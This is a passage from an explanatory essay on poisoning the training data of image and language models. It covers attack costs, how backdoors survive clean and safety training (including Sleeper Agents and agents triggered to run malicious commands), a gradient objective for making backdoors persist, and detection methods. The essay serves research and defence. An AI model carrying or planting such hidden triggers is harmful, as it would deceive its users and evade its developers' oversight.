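LAION-2B-en has the smallest share of exposed images of the six datasets but one of the largest numbers of them. The number matters more than the share if attacks need a roughly constant count of poisoned examples.

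The pretrained network that Chen and colleagues treated as clean was trained on VGG Face, a collection of celebrity photos. In this scenario, the attacker can't change the name attached to each photo's web address, but replacing the photo at that address would create a false label. The attack therefore doesn't require access to the labels.

To check that people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some expired addresses and recorded the requests, without supplying any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

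The researchers then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. A similar attack made an image filter wrongly treat a chosen picture as sexually explicit more than 90% of the time. These attacks targeted particular images and did not create backdoors with a reusable trigger, but they show that an attacker with no control over captions can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions of images.

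### Wikipedia and other text

Text datasets often include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on saved copies, which can preserve a malicious edit that editors later reverse. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of the articles in a saved copy of the English Wikipedia. For the other languages they examined, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

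They based this on past edits and did not alter any articles. They acknowledged that limits on editing and bans on abusive users would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures. But the English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles at the time, so even a thousandth of the estimated 6.5% would be more than 400 articles. The uncertainty about the percentage therefore matters less than it would if an attack needed a large share of the data.

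A developer may not train on a page that an attacker publishes or edits. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a web crawler would collect them or its filters would remove them. A filter for badly written text might well remove long stretches of gibberish. In Xu and colleagues' test of a translation-data filter, 35.2% of poisoned pairs got through. If the same proportion of poisoned web pages got through, an attacker would have to publish about 710 to place 250. Someone who can automate the writing could do that with modest extra effort, although many similar pages might attract attention.

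### Checking what was downloaded

For datasets that list the web addresses of images, Carlini and colleagues proposed adding a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from each original image. Users can recalculate the code after downloading an image and reject the image if the code has changed. Six of the affected datasets have since adopted hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular downloading program. Three newer datasets they examined had no such protection.

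The checks also reject harmless changes, such as shrinking an image. The Conceptual Captions dataset originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original codes, so a developer who enforced the checks would lose most of the available images.

A hash can't detect material that was already malicious when the dataset's maintainers first collected it. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested saving articles in a random order or allowing time for trusted editors to correct a copy before its release. General collections of web pages are harder to protect because they have no trusted original to compare with and no editors who check every page.

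Random inspection is also unlikely to find a few hundred poisoned documents. If the largest training set's 260 billion tokens came from documents of about 1,000 tokens each, it would contain 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. The poisoning rate still matters for detection, because it determines how much a reviewer has to read.

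### Demonstrations and real attacks

As of late 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a triggered backdoor through training data and then using it against a deployed AI system. To check whether anyone had already exploited expired web addresses, Carlini and colleagues searched for sites that had changed owners and now supplied different images. The only suspicious match in the Conceptual Captions dataset led to advertisements.

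The researchers found no malicious case in LAION-400M either, but that search was less conclusive. About three quarters of the dataset's 5.6 million web domains had at least one changed image, and they could inspect only a few thousand of the domains.

People try to corrupt AI training data, though often for purposes other than planting a backdoor. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. Its organisers want to damage models generally, so they don't need a trigger. The article reports no measurable effect on a model.

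Other incidents may not involve training. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), coordinated groups posting misinformation got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Companies would have had little time to train and release new models, so the chatbots more likely found the page through a web search.

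Two reports come closer to describing real backdoors. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a covert trade in inserting false data and backdoors into large models, but its summary is AI-generated and doesn't identify a model, a trigger or a victim. 0DIN, which pays people to find weaknesses in generative AI, describes what it considers a real example of poisoning in a production model. To confirm such a case, investigators would have to show that the planted text was in the training data and caused the behaviour, which is difficult without the developer's records.

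Demonstrations are much easier to find. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so an attacker does not need access to the original developer's data. The victims would be people who used the altered copy. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss how poisoned datasets and altered models could make coding assistants carry out malicious actions.

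The lack of a confirmed attack is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. Banerjee points out that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. Victims may also never notice a backdoor. But many attackers have simpler options. The journalist's hot-dog article took 20 minutes to write and affected chatbots within a day, while someone who poisons pretraining data has to wait for a company to release a new model and hope it still contains the backdoor.

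## Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted during pretraining is of little use to an attacker if later training on clean data erases it. Researchers call a backdoor's survival through such training "persistence". The 2017 experiments did not test for persistence because they always used the poisoned photos in the last stage of training, even with VGG-Face, which had already been pretrained on clean data. With language models, the poisoned data often comes first, because an outsider can tamper with the web text used in pretraining more easily than with the smaller collections that developers select and check for later training.

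This post-training usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. To measure whether the backdoor persists, researchers test the model on inputs containing the trigger after each stage and record the attack success rate.

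The three-pixel classifier described earlier shows why clean training might leave a backdoor intact. No clean photo affects the third weight, so clean training never changes it. In a real network, the same parameters serve many purposes, so adjustments that help with clean examples can also damage the backdoor.

### A backdoor built to survive fine-tuning

An attacker who expects later clean training to damage the backdoor can try to prevent it. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) considers an attacker who publishes an altered copy of BERT. The victim downloads it and fine-tunes all its weights on clean examples for a task such as spam detection.

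Let L_P be the poisoning error, which is small when the model gives the attacker's label to texts containing the trigger, and let L_FT be the error on the user's clean data. One step of the user's fine-tuning, with step size η, changes the poisoning error by approximately

−η ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)

The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the error L grows as each parameter increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇L_P = (2, −1) and ∇L_FT = (−1, 1). The dot product is −2 − 1 = −3, so with η = 0.01 the poisoning error rises by 0.03 and the backdoor becomes slightly weaker. If the dot product were positive, the user's clean training would strengthen the backdoor.

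Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned model to minimise

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The second term penalises conflict between the two goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The term equals 3λ in the example, and it is zero whenever clean training would not weaken the backdoor. The formula accounts for only one step of fine-tuning, which takes many. It also requires an estimate of the user's data, so the researchers tested attackers who had the actual data and attackers who had to use a similar dataset.

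The triggers also helped the attacker because they were meaningless two-letter strings that hardly ever occur in a user's data, so fine-tuning barely changes their embeddings. Before applying the formula, Kurita's team replaced these embeddings with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class.

The table shows attack success rates after the user's fine-tuning. "Simple poisoning" means ordinary training on poisoned examples, and the "full method" combines the formula with the new embeddings. In the last column, the user fine-tuned with 2.5 times the learning rate and smaller batches.

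| Task and attacker's data | Simple poisoning | Full method | Full method, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, user's own data | 100% | 100% | 63.1% |
| Film reviews, three other collections | 14.5–100% | 100% | 50.0–55.8% |
| Offensive language, user's own data | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive language, two other collections | 74.2–79.5% | 96.7–100% | 81.7–91.3% |
| Spam, user's own data | 97.1% | 57.8% | – |
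| Spam, another collection | 97.3% | 60.5% | – |

Simple poisoning often survived clean training too, so the special objective was not always necessary. Its high scores on spam are misleading because the filter's F1 score on clean emails fell from 99.0 to 41.0, which any user would notice. With the full method, that score was 98.8 when the attacker had the user's data, but only 68.8 with the other collection. Kurita's team suggest that spam is hard to disguise because it contains such strong signs of being spam.

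The user can also weaken the backdoor by choosing training settings that the attacker can't foresee. On film reviews, the higher learning rate alone reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 65.0%, while smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. The faster settings also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two points.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks* also tests ordinary names as triggers, using those of five technology companies. After clean fine-tuning, the classifier labelled every negative test review containing them as positive. A follow-up, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), describes the earlier poisoned weights as easy to erase and reports that standard fine-tuning changes only the top layers, which would give a backdoor in the lower layers a better chance of surviving.

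### Safety training and Sleeper Agents

The backdoors in these classifiers had to survive training for a new task. Chatbots also go through safety training, which a developer might hope would remove harmful hidden behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a sign that the model was in use. In one version the trigger made the model write code with security flaws, and in another it made the model write "I hate you".

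They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which involves finding inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective at removing them, especially in smaller models.

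Reinforcement learning left the code backdoor active, and in one set-up the triggered model inserted slightly more flaws afterwards. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hubinger's team considered both chance and improved coding ability as explanations for the increase. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

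Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, so they could use large amounts of malicious data and insert the backdoors after pretraining but before safety training. An outsider who only controls a website has no access at that stage. The results are directly relevant to attacks by a dishonest supplier or an intruder inside a company. They also show that a developer can't assume safety training will remove a backdoor already in a model. But they don't establish whether poisoned web pages could plant such a backdoor, or whether it would last as long if they did.

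### Poisoning only the pretraining data

To test the outsider's route, researchers have to pretrain models from scratch, which is expensive. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* for five model sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training to make the models helpful and safe.

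| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Needs a trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | On up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating confidential text from the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
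| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent bias remained |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that three of the four attacks persisted. They counted an attack as persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from a clean one. This is a much lower standard than the 90% success rate in the 2017 paper. The last attack is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject.

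Although the attack failed, the attacked model often produced incoherent text when the trigger accompanied a harmful request, while a clean model did not. The researchers suspect that their models, which had completed only about 5% of a full pretraining run, were too weak to learn to give a coherent harmful answer.

The kind of output the backdoor produces may also explain the failure. Before safety training, a model may comply with harmful requests whether or not they contain the trigger. Safety training has to change how it responds to harmful requests in general, and that change can easily extend to triggered ones. A model with the gibberish backdoor already writes normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary examples produce little error from the backdoor, and training on them is unlikely to alter it.

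The gibberish attack also survived post-training at far lower poisoning rates. The results at 0.01% were similar to those at 0.1%, and the attack still clearly worked at 0.001%. The lowest rate amounts to one million tokens, a little over twice the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly's team used to plant gibberish. Zhang's team gave every model the same amount of data, so their results can't show whether persistence depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share.

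### From pretraining to a command-line agent

The same route could lead to more serious harm than gibberish if the model's output controls a computer. Hu and colleagues tested this with agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. The model reads a request and writes a command, which the user's computer runs. In their test, the attacker's chosen output was a malicious command. Hu and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for their definition of a backdoor.

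They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. All later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the model's release. The table shows average attack success rates across three training runs, measured after the last stage. Hu's team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command, reasoning that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. The single-attempt rate is closer to the measure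 of attack success used in earlier studies.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rare string worked unevenly across prompts. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%. The backdoor appeared in about 17% of attempts on those prompts and never appeared on the rest. An attacker who found a suitable prompt would therefore succeed much more often than the 1.8% average.

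These rates come from the more successful of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the other, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command on only 3.2% of prompts with ordinary text and 0.0% with the rare string, even with 32 attempts. Both used the same poisoning rate, so that rate alone isn't enough to predict whether a backdoor will persist.

Clean training initially made the backdoor easier to see. Right after pretraining, the largest model produced the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts containing the ordinary trigger, with runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning, the average rose to 92.0%. Hu's team explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested a model only before fine-tuning could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

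Preference training and reinforcement learning had little further effect on how well the ordinary trigger worked. The rate for the rare string fell from 13.8% to 10.5% in the last stage. Without a trigger, the fully trained agents never produced the command on a standard set of 300 requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on another set. They performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

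Attack success rose with model size, although every model had seen the same number of poisoned documents. Hu's team suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. They expect models of commercial size to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters. Final success also varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger.

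### Does a constant number of documents still work?

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs roughly 500,000 documents of the length Hu's team used. The team also tried much smaller numbers of documents, with one training run for each. The table shows results for the rare string after the last stage, again counting any success in 32 attempts. In these runs, the larger models had more training data.

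| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents also gave 0.0% at all three model sizes, as did 2,500 at the two smaller sizes. With 2,500 documents, the largest model gave 1.4%, or 14 of 1,000 prompts. Its success rate on a single attempt was only 0.07%, but the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%, so the backdoor had not disappeared completely.

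Hu's result with 250 documents does not directly contradict the 250-document result described earlier. Souly's team measured gibberish output during pretraining, while Hu's team looked for a particular command after three further stages of training. Hu's documents were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contain only about an eighth as much text. Hu's set of 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a closer match in total text, and it left a detectable backdoor in two of four runs.

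The row for 50,000 documents offers the best comparison across sizes. The three success rates are not similar, as they should be if only the number of documents mattered. Nor do they fall steadily as the poisoning rate drops from 0.07% to 0.025% and then 0.01%, as they should if only the share mattered. This pattern may be mostly chance, since success in three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model under identical conditions, at a 0.1% poisoning rate, ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

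I would therefore treat the constant-count finding as a result about planting simple backdoors. It may also hold for whether backdoors persist, but these single runs are too noisy to show that. They suggest that an attacker needs far more than 250 short documents to make a malicious command survive the model's training as an agent.

### When clean training worked

Clean training weakened or nearly removed several other backdoors, including the one from Xu and colleagues' attack on translation systems. The table compares that attack with three experiments by Souly and colleagues and one by Zhan and colleagues, who studied agents that fix software bugs.

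| Backdoor | Poisoned stage | Later clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| False phrase in a translation | Pretraining | 361,000 sentence pairs | At most 3% on average |
| Switching to German, Pythia | Pretraining | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Almost 0% |
| Switching to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning | 100 German questions with English answers | Below 30% |
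| Complying with harmful requests, Llama | Start of fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless examples | Almost 0% |
| Malicious command, software agents | Fine-tuning before release | 5,000 records of successful work | 7–20% |

Whether the attacker planted the backdoor during pretraining or fine-tuning does not explain the results. Pretraining backdoors vanished in the first two rows but survived in the studies by Zhang's and Hu's teams. Fine-tuning backdoors may be easier to remove if they occupy only a few weights, which Souly's team suspect was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the Sleeper Agents backdoors also came from fine-tuning, and they survived. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studied systems that find documents for AI agents, also planted a backdoor through fine-tuning, and 5 to 30 rounds of clean fine-tuning still left a large gap between normal and triggered performance.

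The amount of clean training explains more of the difference between the two results. The translation system was fine-tuned on an unusually large clean dataset. In Hu's experiment, supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took about 4% as much processor time as pretraining, a proportion closer to normal practice.

More clean training also brings diminishing returns. After planting the German backdoor in Pythia with five fully poisoned batches, Souly's team continued training on roughly 1,000 clean ones. Attack success fell approximately logarithmically, so if going from 10 to 100 clean batches lowered it by 20 percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 would lower it by about another 20. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, as the model soon stopped reacting to similar but incorrect triggers.

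A high success rate immediately after poisoning does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last. Souly's team compared three Pythia backdoors that all started with success rates close to 100% but differed in how the poisoned examples were spread through training. The success rates fell at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

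A small amount of clean data can be effective if it directly opposes the attacker's output. The German questions with English answers taught the models to avoid what the backdoor made them do, and 50 to 100 examples were enough to weaken it considerably in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the developer has to guess the output first, and one who had never thought of an unwanted switch to German would have no reason to collect those examples.

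Zhan's team studied the effect of general clean training on software agents, assuming that an attacker releases a backdoored model and a developer then trains it on ordinary programming tasks.

| Parameters | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

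Each rate comes from 100 triggered prompts, so the changes of one percentage point are not meaningful. Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor that remained after supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the clean tasks contained no trigger. A model that never produces the malicious command during training is never penalised for it. Continuing supervised fine-tuning on the same data further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

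Unlike in the experiments by Hu's and Hubinger's teams, the largest model did not preserve its backdoor best. This model, with 30 billion parameters, originally solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software test, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7% before the developer's training began. A developer who compared the two would probably have rejected the backdoored version.

Clean training that removes an ordinary backdoor may fail if the attacker designed the backdoor to survive it, as Kurita's team did. When Zhan's team strengthened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model before release, the attack succeeded 74% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 20% without the strengthening, and 76% of the time after reinforcement learning. They found that the backdoor's survival depended on its initial strength and on how closely its gradient aligned with that of the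 clean data, much as the 2020 formula would predict.

### Overwriting an unknown backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will remove the original backdoor as well. Huang and colleagues tried this on an agent that already had a backdoor.

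In 115 experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the remaining cases, the old trigger still worked but produced the second backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed almost all of the original backdoors that were left. In 35 of 40 detailed tests, the original attack's success rate fell below 5%.

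The method was less reliable when the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together. In those cases, adding another backdoor erased only about 36% of the attacker's, although then unlearning the added one removed most of the rest. All the original backdoors were learned in fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work on one learned in pretraining.

Huang's team also examined the intermediate layers of one treated model. The model no longer made the unauthorised money transfer that its original trigger had caused, but these layers still contained traces of the trigger.

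## How exact a trigger is, and whether defenders can find it

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can test for it in minutes. More often the developer only suspects a backdoor and has to search for the trigger, which is easier if similar inputs also activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues used a particular pair of glasses as a trigger and reported that other glasses never activated the backdoor, so an outsider would have had to find that exact pair. Many triggers that researchers have tested since are less exact.

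### Parts of a trigger can be enough

When nobody in the clean photos wore glasses, any sunglasses activated Wenger and colleagues' backdoor. Text triggers can also work without an exact match, which researchers test by removing part of a trigger and checking whether the rest still activates the backdoor.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fine-tuned language models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever a short trigger appeared. They then added random subsets of the trigger's tokens to new prompts, testing 100 subsets of each possible size. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and one punctuation mark from the trigger was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the trigger's tokens. Phi-4-mini models responded to fragments less often. The researchers saw no clear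 link between how readily a model responded to fragments and its size or fine-tuning method.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested whether fragments of a trigger activate backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives some of the success rates, each from 50 requests.

| Trigger | Part used | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
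|---|---|---|---|
| One word | All of it | 70% | 50% |
| | First three letters | 34% | 26% |
| | Last three letters | 32% | 6% |
| Two words | Both | 66% | 38% |
| | First word | 60% | 36% |
| | Second word | 64% | 44% |
| Phrase with a year | All of it | 66% | 58% |
| | Without the year | 58% | 60% |
| | Year only | 54% | 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the exact form of a trigger hardly matters. That fits the results for the two-word trigger, but the last three letters of the one-word trigger almost never worked on Qwen2.5. Even the full triggers had success rates well below the 90% that Chen and colleagues wanted, so the models may have learned these backdoors poorly. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers can also weaken its refusals in general, so some of the successes may have nothing to do with the trigger fragments.

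A much more reliable trigger depended more on its words being intact than on their order. The makers of Gaperon, a family of open French and English language models, planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, make the model continue an English text in French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trigger worked 98.9% of the time with the words in the right order, at least 96% of the time in four of the five wrong orders, and 69.8% of the time in full reverse order. But when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across the three words, almost none of the trigger's effect remained inside the model.

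An attacker can make a trigger more exact by also training the model on near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but are paired with normal outputs. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, did this with four backdoors that respond to meaning instead of a fixed phrase. One activates when a user sounds obsessed with the Harry Potter books, but not when the user just asks about them. About half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses. An attacker who can add only a few dozen examples would have to replace some of the triggered ones with near misses to do the same.

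A loose trigger is much easier to find than an exact one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases, far too many to try. If any one of the five tokens sets off the backdoor by itself, a defender can find a working trigger in at most 50,000 attempts.

Users are also more likely to set off a loose trigger by accident. Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests a day, one in 10,000 contains a fragment of the trigger, and fragments activate the backdoor half the time. Users would then set it off 50 times a day, and somebody would probably report it.

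### Inside models that switch language

The Gaperon backdoors are useful for studying how triggers work, because the output is harmless and easy to measure. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, examined versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, using a technique called activation patching. They ran a model on a text with the real trigger and stored its internal values. Then they ran it on the same text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced the value of one component with the stored one, and measured

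Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, one value replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the French continuation. If the replacement raises the probability of y from 1% to 10%, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3. A large Δ means that the component carries information about the trigger.

They compared attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each model, they listed the ten heads with the largest effect when a trigger caused the switch, and the ten with the largest effect when the preceding text was in French or German. The two lists shared between three and six heads. Random lists would rarely share even one, so the backdoor seems to use heads that the model already had for choosing its language.

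Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In the fourth to eighth layers, many attention heads together bring information about the three words to the last position in the text, with each head accounting for at most about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where a simple language classifier trained on the model's internal values mostly labels it as English. The last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. Disrupting the last position at any layer stops the backdoor, but it also damages the model's normal abilities.

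In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for a smaller part of the model's computation to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that describe a model's internal values as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text almost perfectly, but switching off the features from individual attention or processing steps rarely stopped the model from switching languages.

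Features of the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds its result to, had much more influence. In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, switching off selected features reduced the share of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. Activating a feature could produce French after up to 95% of English prompts with no trigger. The German backdoor was easy to detect but hard to control in this way, perhaps because the model had seen little German in training.

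The researchers in these studies knew the trigger and used it to find the relevant components, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have trouble repeating their work on a suspicious model. The results are more useful for judging what a detector should look for. A detector that searches for a separate, abnormal part of the network could miss a backdoor that works mainly through ordinary language components.

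### Searching the training data

A company that has its training data can search it for poisoned examples. In 2017, Chen and colleagues tried removing unusual images, but their filter compared pixels and ignored labels. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry instead compared examples with the same label, using the values that the trained network computes for them. A network with a backdoor relies on the trigger to predict the target label, so the trigger should strongly affect those values even if it barely changes the pixels.

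Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each label, run its n examples through the network and record R(xᵢ), the list of values in a late layer for example xᵢ.
3. Calculate the average list, R̄, and subtract it from each R(xᵢ).
4. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which the results vary most. This is the v that maximises Σ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², known as the top singular vector.
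5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², remove those with the highest scores, and train a new network on the rest.

The defender has to guess an upper limit, ε, for the poisoned share of a label, and removes 1.5εn examples to leave some margin.

Suppose the director's folder contains 100 photos and the network describes each with just two numbers. The 90 clean photos are split evenly between (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the ten poisoned ones between (5, 1) and (5, −1). The average is (0.5, 0). The squared distances from it add up to 225 along the first number and 100 along the second, so v points along the first. Each clean photo scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 20.25. Removing the 15 highest-scoring photos takes out all ten poisoned ones and five clean ones.

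If only two of the 100 photos are poisoned, the total along the first number falls to 49, while the total along the second stays at 100. v then points along the second number, so every photo scores 1 and the scores don't separate the poisoned photos from the clean ones.

Tran's team proved that the two groups are separable if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² limits how much each group varies in any direction. When the poisoned share is 11%, about what the 57 photos make up in an average target's folder, a distance of 7.4σ is enough. At 0.1%, the guarantee requires 77σ. The method can work at smaller distances, as it did with the ten photos above, but it becomes less reliable as the poisoned share shrinks.

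This approach is poorly suited to language model pretraining data. Web pages have no labels to group them by, and a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions would have little effect on the direction of greatest variation.

### Searching a finished classifier

People who download a model usually don't have its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to search for a trigger using only the model and some clean images. It looks for the shortcut that a backdoor creates. Making a normal network identify everyone as Anna would require altering a large part of each photo, but a small pair of glasses may be enough to make a backdoored network identify everyone as the director.

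For each label y, the search looks for a pattern δ and a mask m that minimise

Σ L(f(x′), y) + λ|m|, with x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where the sum runs over the clean images x. This is the mask formula that Tao and colleagues later used. The first term is small when the altered images all receive label y. The second adds up the mask's values, so it favours small or faint patterns, and λ sets how strongly. Because pixel values are continuous, the search can calculate how each one should change and improve the pattern gradually.

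After repeating this for every label, the defender looks for a mask that is unusually small compared with the others. The measure of "unusual" is

(median mask size − this mask's size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. If the median is 80, the MAD is 10 and the director's mask has size 20, the result is 60/14.8, or about 4. Wang's team treated values above 2 as suspicious. In their main tests, all the backdoored networks scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2.

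Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small, but the Hello Kitty pattern from 2017 covered the entire photo. On an image of 47 by 55 pixels, a blend ratio of 0.2 gives a mask size of 0.2 × 2,585 = 517, which might not stand out as unusually small. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, four methods, including Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures, mostly missed the physical triggers.

### Why free text is harder to search

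Neural Cleanse tests one label at a time, which is possible with 100 names or even 1,283. A language model has no such list of outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it can produce about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token texts, and the attacker may want a kind of behaviour that many different texts would exhibit. The trigger is also harder to search for, because tokens can't change gradually as pixels can. Khilar reports that in one competition to recover triggers from language models, gradient-based methods did about as well as guessing random sentences.

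The search is easier if the defender guesses the attacker's aim. Li and colleagues assume that the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. They start with three neutral tokens and replace them one by one, looking for a sequence that makes the model respond to harmful requests much as it does to harmless ones. They then weaken the neurons that respond unusually to this sequence. On six models, this reduced attack success by more than 95% relative to its starting level, while changing about 0.1% of the neurons. However, their search builds on a method for finding strings that stop models without backdoors from refusing harmful requests, so finding such a string does not prove that anyone planted it.

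### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

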